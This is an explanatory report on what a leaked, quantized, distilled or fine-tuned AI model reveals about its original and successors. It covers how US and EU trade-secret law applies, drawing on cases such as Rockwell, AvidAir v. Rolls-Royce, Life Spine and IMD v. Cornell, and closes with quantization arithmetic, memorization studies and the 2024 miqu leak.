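# What a leaked older or compressed AI model reveals, and whether later models and training recipes stay secret

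## Leaked models and the separate secrets behind them

In October 2026 Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed that intruders had entered a number of its customers' accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "datasets and incomplete models" in some of those accounts.

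A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly everything it can do depends on its *weights*, the numbers (often many billions of them) set by training. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model, so companies that sell access to a model usually guard its files. Some files still leak, and they may contain a compressed copy, an early prototype, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Here, a *leaked model* is any such file that got out without the developer's permission, and a *successor model* is a later model by the same developer that has not leaked.

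Such a leak raises the technical question of how much an outsider can work out from the file about the original model, how the developer trained it, and later models. It also raises the legal question of whether trade-secret law still protects whatever the outsider cannot work out. Both answers depend on what a developer produces while building a model, which includes more than the weights.

### From architecture to finished model

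A developer begins with the *architecture*, the structure into which the weights fit. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer uses *attention heads* to combine information from different places in the text, then processes each place separately. The developer chooses the number of layers and heads and the width of each layer, which is how many numbers represent each place in the text. Some designs split part of every layer into parallel blocks, called *experts*, and send each piece of text through only a few. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 16 billion weights but uses 2.8 billion at a time.

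Developers often start from a published design. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a small open model that uses a modified version of Meta's Llama architecture, in which groups of attention heads share some of their working memory. Before adopting that change, Hugging Face tested it on a 3-billion-weight model and found that it saved memory without reducing performance.

The *tokenizer* is a fixed list of numbered text fragments, called *tokens*, with rules for cutting a text into them. The model learns a separate set of weights for each token, so the developer has to settle the list before training begins.

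Training then starts from random weights. A program feeds text to the model, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual next token, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. For Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), this stage covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The text comes from a *data mixture*, in which web pages, code, mathematics and other sources each have a share. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promises a full description of its mixture, listing every source, its size in tokens, the number of times training repeats it and its resulting contribution, for each of three phases. For example, a source of 10 billion tokens repeated four times contributes 40 billion.

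The program saves the weights to disk at intervals. Each save is a *checkpoint*, and the one at the end of this long stage is the *base model*, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Many developers first give it a shorter round of *mid-training* on a more selective mixture, and then turn to *post-training*. The Instella-MoE developers used three kinds of post-training in order: supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers; direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers with the better one marked; and reinforcement learning, which uses scores given to the model's own attempts.

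Each training stage starts from the previous stage's file and produces a new one, usually with the same architecture but different weights. For the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists five successive files from base model to final model. A commercial developer might offer customers only the last file in such a series. The *training recipe* is everything that produced the series: the data, its proportions and order, the settings and the procedures.

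### The forms in which a model escapes

The simplest kind of leak is a complete copy of the finished weights. A *quantized copy* stores the same weights with fewer bits for each. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantization programs typically divide the weights into small blocks, store a scale for each block and round every weight to the nearest step on that scale. The rounding discards detail, but the model often behaves much as before and runs on cheaper hardware, which gives people a reason to make and share such copies. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the Mistral model leaked in 2024 was a quantized copy of an already old model.

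A checkpoint from the middle of a training run normally shares its architecture, and much of its data, with the finished model, whereas an early prototype may belong to a design that the developer later dropped. A leak can also include several versions of a model. The makers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, publish its major intermediate checkpoints and a separate repository for each post-training stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that they do this so others can inspect the model's lineage step by step. If a closed developer keeps a similar series on its servers, an intruder could steal the whole series at once.

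A *fine-tuned variant* is an existing model that someone, not necessarily the original developer, has trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, Hugging Face researchers made Zephyr-7B by putting a Mistral base model through two more rounds of training. This further training adjusts the base developer's weights using the second party's data. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model and the result leaks, the file may therefore contain secrets belonging to both the developer and the customer.

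A *distilled student* is further removed from its source. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) describes how a large "teacher" model answers a broad range of inputs and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce the answers. The student has its own weights and can have a different architecture, because it needs only the teacher's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to get cheaper ones, as Tishler notes, so a small leaked model may be the student of a large one that was never leaked. Outsiders can also distil a model by querying it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing so through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The result in that case is not a leaked model in the sense used here, because no file was leaked.

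### The legal test for a trade secret

Trade-secret law protects information without any registration, for as long as the information stays secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners a federal civil claim and amended a definition that Congress had enacted in 1996. That definition, in section 1839(3) of title 18, opens broadly: United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including formulas, compilations, prototypes, processes and computer code. It then imposes two conditions:

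- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has economic value of its own because other people do not generally know it and could not readily ascertain it by proper means.

The other people are those who could profit from the information. Until 2016 the test referred to "the public" instead. Now a training method familiar to every AI laboratory fails the test even if the public has never heard of it. Information is *readily ascertainable* if someone could learn it by lawful means without substantial time, effort or expense. Much of the technical evidence on leaked models is relevant here because it shows how much work it takes to draw a given inference from them. Whether studying a leaked file counts as a lawful means is a separate question.

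The second condition combines secrecy and value. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for criminal juries in the federal circuit that includes California, separates them, giving three requirements: actual secrecy, reasonable measures, and value that comes from the secrecy.

European law sets the same three requirements. Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which member states implement through national law, requires secrecy, commercial value because of that secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it. Information is secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the definition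 follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

The words about configuration and assembly fit AI development closely. The developers of the German and English model drew the vast majority of its pretraining data from openly available collections. A rival who knew the name of every collection still could not have rebuilt the corpus without knowing how much of each was used and how often it was repeated, so the developers promised to release those details too. If they had withheld them, the assembly would have been secret even though the components were public. Lawyers call this kind of claim a *combination secret*. The American definition has no matching phrase, though its list of protectable information includes compilations.

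### Seven claims in place of one

Tishler, a practising lawyer, writes that the weights of leading models, and the proprietary methods that produced them, "comfortably satisfy" the American test. This opinion assumes that the owner has kept the information secret. Once a copy has leaked, the secrecy of the weights, the methods and any other information behind the model has to be assessed separately, because the statutes protect information, and each of these can become known at a different time.

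| Claimed secret | What it consists of | What a leak leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked weights | The numbers in the escaped file | Whether they are still secret at all |
| The full-precision original | The numbers before rounding | Whether anyone can restore the lost detail |
| The architecture | Layers, widths, attention heads, experts | How much of it the file exposes, and how much was public before |
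| The training data and mixture | The texts, their shares and their order | Whether the weights hold usable traces of them |
| The training methods | Settings, code and procedures for each stage | Whether finished weights allow inferences about the process |
| The know-how about failures | Rejected designs, abandoned runs, bugs and their repair | Whether a successful model holds any trace of failed ones |
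| The successor's weights | The numbers in a later model that has not leaked | Whether the older numbers help anyone to approximate them |

Open developers already treat most of these as separate things. The Apertus team groups its release into models, code and datasets, and the Instella-MoE team publishes training configurations, data mixtures and code in addition to checkpoints. Neither would need to do so if readers could work out the rest from the weights alone. This is good evidence that a weight file is no substitute for the recipe, but weaker evidence that the recipe stays hidden, since a patient analyst might still recover parts of it from the weights.

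Some rows cover more than one secret. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, scores the data's size, languages, subject domains and sources separately. A developer could lose control of one of these and still keep the others secret.

Companies also claim trade secrets in training data alone. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law on training-data disclosure, arguing that its datasets and how it uses them are trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The law asks only for high-level summaries, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), so the dispute is partly about how general a description can be and still reveal a secret. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to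 suspend the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

Know-how about failures is the hardest item to find in any file. Published reports "only show what worked", according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), and leave out the sudden jumps in error and the obscure bugs that cost a team its time. Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, goes further and says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. (The lecture abstract shares much of its wording with the playbook, so the two amount to one witness.)

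Steerling-8B's development gives a small example of such know-how. The model's developers tried four mid-training mixtures on 10 billion tokens each, then trained for 150 billion tokens on the only one that improved every benchmark score. The final weights come from that mixture, and the other three trials produced separate files. The developers published the comparison, but if they had kept it private, a rival facing the same choice might have had to pay to repeat the three losing trials.

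Trade secret law protects only some of this knowledge. The recitals to the European Union directive exclude the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work from the definition of a trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, facts an employee has only memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the ordinary test. An engineer's general sense of when a training run is going wrong would probably be unprotected in Europe. A recorded set of results from failed runs is much more likely to qualify for protection.

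How much a leaked model reveals about its successor depends on how much the developer changed between them. Hugging Face changed both the architecture and the data mixture between SmolLM3 and its predecessors, so a leaked predecessor would have been a poor guide to either. If a developer instead keeps the old base model and only repeats the post-training, the leaked file may contain the successor's architecture, its tokenizer and a close approximation of most of its weights, even though the weights look like the safest item because nobody outside the developer has them.

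## How trade-secret law treats a partial or outdated disclosure

American courts assess the information behind a product item by item, so a company that has lost control of one piece can still protect the rest. Posner (1991) wrote the opinion in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated* for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states. He thought it obvious that a firm that makes public some of its documents, or part of one, keeps its trade secrets in what it has not disclosed.

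Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and replacement parts for them. Every buyer of a press received assembly drawings, which showed how the parts fitted together. Rockwell withheld its "piece part" drawings, which gave the materials, dimensions, tolerances and manufacturing methods for individual parts. It showed them only to its engineers and outside machine shops, and required both to sign confidentiality agreements. When Rockwell sued DEV, a competitor whose president had once worked for Rockwell, it found that DEV had 100 of these drawings. The trial judge still ruled for DEV, finding that Rockwell had done too little to protect its secrets, partly because customers had thousands of its drawings. On appeal, Judge Posner pointed out that these were assembly drawings, in which Rockwell claimed no secrets, and sent the case back.

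DEV also objected that some of the parts belonged to presses Rockwell had stopped making. Posner replied that presses last a long time and their owners need parts, so age alone did not make the drawings worthless. Age alone would likewise not make a superseded AI model worthless if customers still use it. Rockwell had also given customers a few piece part drawings of obsolete parts, but this did not matter because those drawings were not among the ones in dispute.

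Posner also rejected DEV's suggestion that a firm forfeits its real secrets if it claims secrecy for things that are not secret, an argument a developer might face after a leak. He wrote that no such doctrine exists and that one would punish firms for being cautious. A developer that claims all seven kinds of secret behind a leaked model could therefore lose its claim to the architecture without losing its claim to the data mixture.

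### Thirteen revisions of one repair document

A dispute over helicopter engines is closer to the case of an outdated model, because anyone could get the old version of a document while its owner guarded the new one. The engine was the Model 250, which Rolls-Royce makes for civilian and military helicopters. A workshop that overhauls one has to certify that it followed a procedure approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator. That procedure relied on technical letters that the manufacturer issued and occasionally revised. One of these letters, DOIL 24, covered the compressor case, the module in which a Missouri company called AvidAir specialised.

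Allison made the engine until Rolls-Royce bought the company in 1995. At first it did little to control the letters, and independent workshops that used them emerged. AvidAir collected Revisions 1 to 7 of DOIL 24 from various sources during the 1990s. According to Melloy (2011) in *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corporation*, Allison tightened control in 1994. It appointed 25 authorised maintenance centres, stopped supplying the letters to anyone else, and had each centre agree not to pass them on and to return them when the relationship ended.

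AvidAir was not one of the centres. In 2003, after a complaint from Rolls-Royce, FAA inspectors found that AvidAir was not following the latest version, Revision 13. AvidAir then obtained a copy without Rolls-Royce's permission, adopted its new measurements and certified that it complied. In 2006 it asked a federal court to declare that DOIL 24 was not a trade secret, arguing that Revision 13 was substantially the same as the earlier public revisions. Rolls-Royce sued AvidAir for misappropriation three days later.

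In the trial court's order, also titled *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corporation*, Smith (2009) sorted the revisions by how the owner had controlled them. Rolls-Royce wanted protection from Revision 5 onward. For the years before 1994, it could point only to a policy manual reserving the letters for approved distributors. No contract bound the distributors to secrecy, and the letters carried no secrecy notice. A 1992 company memo recorded that Allison did not object to another firm reprinting them. Smith also found the 1994 agreements too vague to cover the letters clearly, and dated the first secrecy notices to some time after Rolls-Royce took over. (Melloy's account puts them in 1994.) The evidence did not show exactly when each control began, so it was unclear whether the controls applied to Revision 11.

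| Revisions of DOIL 24 | What the owner had done to control them | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | No binding duty on recipients and no secrecy notice | Not trade secrets |
| 11 | Unclear from the evidence | Left undecided |
| 12 and 13 | Contracts restricting distribution, and a notice on the document | Trade secrets |

AvidAir appealed to the Eighth Circuit, arguing mainly that the new content in the later revisions was trivial. Melloy, writing for the court, accepted that much of the content was already public but did not think this decided the case. A compilation of secret and public information can qualify as a trade secret if the combination gives a competitive advantage and rivals cannot readily ascertain it. Melloy also cited an earlier decision under which a unique combination may qualify even if every element is public, as long as combining them adds value.

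Melloy contrasted trade secrets with patents when considering the size of the changes. A patent applicant has to show that an invention is new and not obvious, but a trade secret depends on "the value of a secret, not the merit of its technical improvements". The court therefore did not need to decide whether Revision 13 was better engineered than Revision 10, as long as Revision 13 had value of its own. Smith had similarly not required Rolls-Royce to show how much it had spent on each change, only that it had spent time and money and that AvidAir was taking the results without permission.

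Melloy held that the new figures could be protected even if AvidAir could have worked them out for itself, and that the test is whether duplicating the information would take "a substantial investment of time, effort, and energy". AvidAir did not dispute that the updates came from Rolls-Royce's own research and testing, or that it had avoided the expense of reverse engineering by acquiring the documents. Its repeated attempts to get them also counted against it, because a company does not usually go to such trouble for information that is worthless or easy to find.

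A jury awarded Rolls-Royce $350,000 in actual damages, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the result. The narrow injunction required AvidAir to return the protected documents, but allowed it to keep overhauling Model 250 engines with procedures developed from public knowledge and to ask the FAA to approve those procedures. AvidAir's copy of Revision 1 was lawful even though it shared some content with the protected Revision 13, but having it did not entitle AvidAir to take the whole of Revision 13.

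On this reasoning, a developer whose old model has leaked would keep its rights in any changes it made afterwards, even modest ones, but would have no claim to the parts that were already public. It would first have to identify the public parts.

AvidAir also argued that Revision 13, the protected version, was freely available in the industry, and Smith was willing to assume that many companies had improperly obtained it. That did not defeat the claim, because the law requires only reasonable precautions. In 2009 AvidAir bought the technical library of a business attached to one of the authorised centres. It argued that the purchase was lawful, but both courts disagreed because the centre had no right to pass the letters on. A company that buys a leaked model from someone who was bound to keep it secret would face the same objection. The ruling is weaker support for a developer whose file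 anyone can download, because the copies in this case circulated among repair shops.

### Keeping the exact figures

AvidAir's early revisions were old, but a company can also keep part of a current product's design secret while showing the product to the public. The maker of a spinal implant did this in the Seventh Circuit case *Life Spine, Inc. v. Aegis Spine, Inc.* (2021). Life Spine's ProLift is a small cage that a surgeon places in the spine and expands to restore the height of a damaged disc. Life Spine patented it, displayed it at industry conventions and sold it to hospitals. Its distributor, Aegis, promised not to reverse-engineer the device or share confidential information, then helped its South Korean parent company, L&K, develop a competing implant.

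Aegis argued that Life Spine's patent, public displays and sales had left nothing to protect. The judges agreed that information in the public domain cannot be a trade secret, but they treated it as a question of fact whether Life Spine had disclosed the particular information it was claiming. That information was the precise dimensions of the components and the way they connected. Life Spine had spent more than three years working out those dimensions by trial and error, sometimes changing a component by a fraction of a millimetre. The patent described the components and how they worked together but gave no exact measurements, and the marketing material contained only "rounded approximations".

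Anyone with unrestricted access to a ProLift and specialised measuring equipment could have found the exact figures. Life Spine's case depended on giving that access only to people who had signed a confidentiality agreement. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the judges examined in detail how access worked in practice. Company representatives supervised visitors who handled the device at displays. Hospitals received it in sealed boxes for scheduled operations, and the judges doubted that a surgeon would secretly unpack one and measure it.

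The Seventh Circuit upheld an order keeping the rival implant off the market while the case continued. That ruling carries less weight than a final judgment because the appeal judges asked only whether the trial judge had clearly erred in finding that the dimensions were still secret. The parties settled for $8 million in December 2023, according to Law360's *Life Spine, Inc. v. Aegis Spine, Inc.*

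Under the Life Spine reasoning about rounding, a leaked compressed model with rounded weights would not by itself disclose the exact weights. The developer would still have to show that the lost precision has economic value. That is easy to show for an implant that must withstand decades of pressure in a patient's spine, but harder for a language model, which often behaves much the same after rounding.

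In other respects the decision helps developers less. *Seventh Circuit Upholds Preliminary Injunction in Trade Secret Misappropriation Suit*, from Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog, notes the court accepted that information cannot be a trade secret if people can readily ascertain it by examining a publicly sold or displayed product. Anyone with a model file has the kind of access that Life Spine refused to give, and can use software to read the number of layers and their widths without special equipment. L&K did receive a ProLift and the dimensions remained protected, but L&K had obtained the device through Aegis's broken promises, and the rest of the industry still had no access. A developer whose file has spread across the internet could say that the original leaker got it through broken promises, but not that the rest of the industry has no access.

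### Programs sold without their source code

Software companies have long sold programs while keeping secret the *source code*, the human-readable text that programmers write. A compiler translates source code into *machine code* (also called object code or executable code), which the computer runs, and customers often receive only the machine code. *Trade secrets and software*, a set of notes from the University of Utah, explains that wide distribution of machine code need not reveal the source code, because the translation discards the programmers' comments and the labels that help a reader understand the program's data and structure. A customer therefore cannot easily reconstruct the source code.

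Data General, a computer maker, relied on this distinction in a suit over ADEX, its program for diagnosing faults in its own MV computers. It accused Grumman Systems Support of acquiring, copying and using the program (Stahl 1994, *Data General v. Grumman Systems*). A jury agreed and awarded $27,417,000. The jury also found copyright infringement and awarded the same amount for it, but Data General could collect that sum only once. In the trial court, Skinner added $9 million because Grumman had taken the trade secrets wilfully (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Add a Party*).

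Skinner upheld the trade-secret verdict too. Even people with a working copy of ADEX could not discover its secrets, because Data General distributed it only as object code, which is practically unreadable to humans. On this view, losing control of a working copy does not automatically give away the knowledge of how it was made.

A model's weights resemble machine code in that respect. A person can run them, but opening the file shows only numbers. The training recipe and the record of failed experiments would then correspond to the source code and the programmers' notes. The recipe may be even better hidden than source code. A compiler translates a program instruction by instruction, so a patient engineer can often recover much of the program's logic, whereas training condenses trillions of tokens into a file that doesn't list them.

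But secrecy may benefit the owner of a recipe less than the owner of source code. A rival with only machine code finds it hard to change or extend the program, whereas one with only a model's weights can fine-tune them for a new purpose without knowing how the developer produced them. After the weights leak, the recipe could still be a trade secret even though the developer had lost much of the commercial lead it gave them.

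### Claims that earlier disclosures defeated

Some owners have lost trade-secret claims because the version they guarded held nothing that was not already available elsewhere. The leading example is the Second Circuit's *Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co. v. Mortensen* (2010), which concerned insurance agents who left Nationwide for its competitors around the end of 1999 and took their customers' details with them. The agents had kept these details in paper files at their own offices and had also entered them in a password-protected computer system that Nationwide leased to them. On appeal, Nationwide dropped its claim over the paper files and focused on print-outs from the computer system, presumably because the password made them look more like secrets.

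This strategy defeated the claim. Nationwide's lawyer conceded that the print-outs contained the same information as the files, and the court could not see how the files could be secret when anyone could get the information from a folder in the same office. "It is not the medium that matters here", the judges wrote. The system had condensed and organised the information and could produce insurance quotes from it, but none of this made the contents a trade secret.

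Melloy cited this decision in AvidAir as contrary authority, and the two courts do differ in attitude. The Eighth Circuit relied on an Indiana decision under which the effort of compiling useful information deserves protection even when the information is generally known. The Second Circuit gave Nationwide no credit for organising its customers' details. The cases are easy to reconcile on their facts, though, because Revision 13 contained new measurements that nobody could find in Revision 10, while the print-outs contained nothing new.

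An AI developer would therefore create no new secret by converting a leaked model to another file format or moving an identical copy to a better-guarded server. A court that followed Mortensen might also decline to protect a well-organized internal catalogue of public datasets. The proportions in which the developer mixed those datasets would have a stronger claim to protection, because the datasets do not reveal them.

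The more recent setback for owners came in April 2026, when the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that specialises in patents, decided *International Medical Devices, Inc. v. Cornell* (published by FindLaw). The company makes a cosmetic penile implant. In 2018 its owner, the urologist James Elist, described planned improvements at a training session for surgeons. One of the surgeons, Robert Cornell, had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and later developed a competing implant with several associates. A jury found that they had misappropriated four trade secrets, and the trial judge awarded about $5.8 million in royalties and $11.5 million in exemplary damages. The Federal Circuit cancelled both awards because it concluded that none of the four had been a trade secret.

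The first claimed secret was the use of internal pockets to make a silicone implant softer. A 1992 patent had already described internal cavities that did this. Elist's side replied that nobody had ever built the patented device, and that it was meant to treat erectile dysfunction, not to change appearance. The court rejected both replies because publication in a patent makes an idea generally known whether or not anyone uses it, and a known solution does not become secret when someone applies it to a related product with the same problem. The court compared an earlier case in which a claimant had used air bubbles under the hull to reduce drag on jet skis, a method already known for boats.

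The second claim, to mesh tabs near the tip of the implant, failed because a 1980 patent had disclosed them. The third claim, which paired those tabs with absorbable stitches, is the most useful for judging combination secrets. The 1980 patent mentioned stitching the mesh in place but didn't specify the kind of stitch. Experts on both sides agreed that absorbable stitches had long been known and that surgeons generally preferred them for such operations. Anyone competent would have chosen them, so the combination was not secret. The court compared the patent's omission to a bread label that lists yeast without specifying that the yeast is dry.

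The last claim covered a list of surgical instruments. The court did not consider whether the contents were well known, because the company had emailed the list to another business without requiring confidentiality.

The court applied California law, which matters because several leading AI developers are based in the state. California's statute does not use the words "readily ascertainable", which appear in the federal definition and in the statutes at issue in AvidAir and Mortensen. The omission made little difference because the judges relied on California decisions holding that information a competitor can readily ascertain has no independent value from secrecy, and that "self-evident variants" of known methods get no protection. The losing side asked for a rehearing in May 2026, according to Law360's *International Medical Devices, Inc. v. Cornell*.

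Published AI research papers would have the same effect on a secrecy claim as the old patents. The Instella-MoE paper, for example, gives the order of the model's post-training stages. Another developer could not now claim that sequence as a secret, whether or not one of its own models had leaked. A developer would probably also fail if it took a published method for training on mathematics and claimed only the idea of using it on code as a secret, unless code raised a different problem or needed a different solution.

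### General ideas and exact specifications

The two groups of decisions differ mainly in how much the claimed secret added to what people already had. Rolls-Royce could point to new measurements, but Nationwide had only the information already in its agents' filing cabinets. How precisely the owner described the secret also mattered. Life Spine claimed exact dimensions. International Medical Devices claimed pockets, mesh tabs and absorbable stitches without giving dimensions, and each of these features was already in older documents or commonly known to surgeons.

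In an opinion available on FindLaw, the Federal Circuit drew this distinction using a 1965 case about tape recorders. The maker of an unusually accurate machine could not claim the general approach of using lighter rotating parts and a more responsive control system as a trade secret, because it followed from principles any engineer in the field knew. The maker could claim the specifications of the parts and their relationship to one another, which it had reached through "painstaking research and extensive trial and error".

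So an old disclosure leaves a later secret intact if the owner can identify specific information that the earlier material lacks and that a competent rival could not supply without substantial work. The owner must also have kept that information under control. Suppose a leaked model was trained on web text and code, and its successor on the same sources with more code towards the end. A claim to "adding code late in training" looks like the claim to internal pockets, because other developers already use a more selective mixture at that stage. A claim to the exact share of each source at each stage, chosen after many costly trials, looks much more like Revision 13.

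A precisely defined trade secret gets narrower protection. Rolls-Royce got its documents back, but the injunction did not stop AvidAir from overhauling the same engines by another method. Similarly, if a developer protects one exact mixture, a rival may be able to reach a similar result with a different one.

### Differences between a model and a repair manual

None of these rulings concerns an AI model, so a court could apply them to the leak of an earlier model only by analogy. The comparison with AvidAir, though the most tempting, has some weak points.

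Revision 13 owed much of its value to regulation. A workshop had to certify that it had followed an approved procedure, so the current document was worth having even if it differed from the old one in only a few measurements. Smith called this its greatest value. No regulator requires an AI company to train its models by a rival's latest recipe. A developer that wanted to protect a small change to its data mixture would have to show the change's value in another way, for instance through better test results or the cost of the experiments that led to it. The developer would not have this difficulty with the weights of a much stronger successor, since customers pay to use them. The decision is therefore least reliable as a guide to small refinements, even though its reasoning seems most helpful for protecting them.

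Another difference is that Allison let the early revisions circulate, whereas the leaked model was stolen. In one sense this strengthens the developer's position. If an owner can hand out ten versions of a document and still protect the twelfth, a developer that lost one version to a thief ought to be treated at least as well. But because AvidAir was free to use the old revisions, the courts never had to decide what a rival may do with an old version that someone took without permission. A developer might argue that even the leaked model remains its secret as against the thief and anyone who knowingly received it from the thief. Rockwell gives that argument some support, because Posner distinguished an owner who abandons a secret by giving it away without restriction from one who loses it through somebody else's wrongdoing.

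Model versions are also hard to compare. The magistrate judge in AvidAir could compare Revision 13 with its predecessors and examine three changes in turn, but further training can slightly alter nearly every weight in a model while leaving most of its behaviour unchanged. It is not obvious whether a court should treat the result as billions of new numbers or, as in Mortensen, as largely the same information in another form.

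A repair letter also contains only what its writers put into it, all of which an engineer can find by reading, but a weight file may hold traces of the training data or process that the developer never meant to record and that no one can see by looking at the numbers. How much of the recipe can be recovered from the file depends on the methods available for analysis. As those methods improve, a detail that was hidden when the file leaked may become readily ascertainable a few years later without another leak.

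## From a compressed or derived copy back to the original model

How much a leaked copy reveals about the original model depends mainly on how the copy was made. Quantization rounds each of the original weights, so a quantized copy behaves much like the original, but nobody can recover the exact weights from it. Distillation trains new weights on the original's outputs, so a distilled copy shares much of the original's behaviour but usually none of its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a base model. An outsider usually can't separate those changes from the base weights with only one fine-tuned variant, but can sometimes use several variants of the same base to recover a base model that never leaked.

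### The arithmetic of rounding

In the simplest kind of quantization, the scale for each block of weights has evenly spaced marks from the smallest weight to the largest. With *b* bits per weight there are 2^b marks, so the distance between neighbouring marks is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

and rounding moves no weight by more than half a step. Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.15 and 0.15. Four bits give 16 marks with 15 gaps between them, so the step is 0.30 / 15 = 0.02 and the largest possible error is 0.01. Eight bits give 255 gaps, which cuts the step to about 0.0012 and the largest error to about 0.0006.

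The program stores the number of the mark in place of the weight. In the 4-bit example, mark 10 (counting from zero) stands for −0.15 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.05. The program records a 10 for original weights of both 0.0437 and 0.0581. Converting the file back to 16 bits per weight writes 0.05 in both places and doesn't recover the lost digits. Anyone with the file can tell only that each original weight was between 0.04 and 0.06.

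Better quantization programs round to unevenly spaced values, or choose the roundings so that their errors partly cancel. This helps preserve the model's behaviour, but each rounded value could still have come from many possible originals. An outsider could also train the converted copy further to repair its behaviour, but the new digits would come from that training and would not match the developer's.

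People accept the loss because the files are much smaller. Compressing Llama 3.1-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to 35, so it needs one large graphics processor instead of at least two, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026).

### What survives compression

The missing digits matter much less to someone who only wants to use the model. Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on quantized versions of Llama 3.1 in three sizes. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises their results: one 8-bit format lost no measurable accuracy, another lost 1 to 3%, and storing the weights at 4 bits rivalled 8 bits in many tests.

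Results are similar for smaller models. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) compiles public results for models with 9 to 20 billion weights. The 4-bit versions lost 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and up to about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In *OSFP4* (2026), a Mistral model with 7 billion weights kept 98.0% to 99.6% of its average score on seven benchmarks, depending on the 4-bit method.

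The choice of compression method can matter more than these figures suggest. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that 8-bit models usually stayed within 2.5% of full-precision performance, but five of the six 4-bit methods caused substantial drops on most tasks. A leaked 4-bit copy therefore retains nearly all of the original model's ability or noticeably less, depending on how well it was compressed.

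Much of the text a model has memorized also survives. Language models can sometimes continue a passage from their training data word for word, and Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, measured how often they still do so after quantization. Sasi used the Pythia models because both their training text and lists of the passages they memorized are public. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a listed passage and succeeded only if it produced the next 32 exactly. Sasi also measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text, to check general ability.

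| Pythia model | Memorized passages kept at 8 bits | General ability kept at 8 bits | Memorized passages kept at 4 bits | General ability kept at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | 97% | 98% | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million weights | 97% | 99% | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion weights | 99.5% | 99.7% | 72% | 96% |

At 4 bits, every model lost memorized passages faster than it lost general ability. Sasi suggests that exact wording depends on precise weight values, whereas general ability is spread more widely across the weights and survives rounding. The largest model still reproduced 72% of its memorized passages. With a simpler rounding method, which Sasi wrote as a check, it kept 60% of the passages and 91% of its general ability.

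Sasi concludes that the surviving share grows with model size. The evidence is weak, because the middle model kept less than the smallest one and the trend depends on a single larger model. Most commercial models have far more than a billion weights, so any figure for them is a guess. But a developer could not safely assume that compression had removed private or secret text from a leaked copy.

Sasi cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that compressing a model by quantization can restore knowledge its developer had trained it to lose. A plausible explanation is that the removal moved most weights by less than one rounding step, so many of them round to the same values as before. A leaked quantized copy might then reveal text that a user of the full-precision model could not get.

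### The miqu leak of January 2024

The best-known leak of a quantized model began on about 28 January 2024, when an account called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan linked to the files the same day. The uploader's notes, *miqu 70b*, did not name a developer, but the prompt format they specified (the layout a user's messages must follow) was the one used by the French company Mistral. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered publicly whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

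The Decoder reported that the model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early community tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company had already released a model by posting just a download link.

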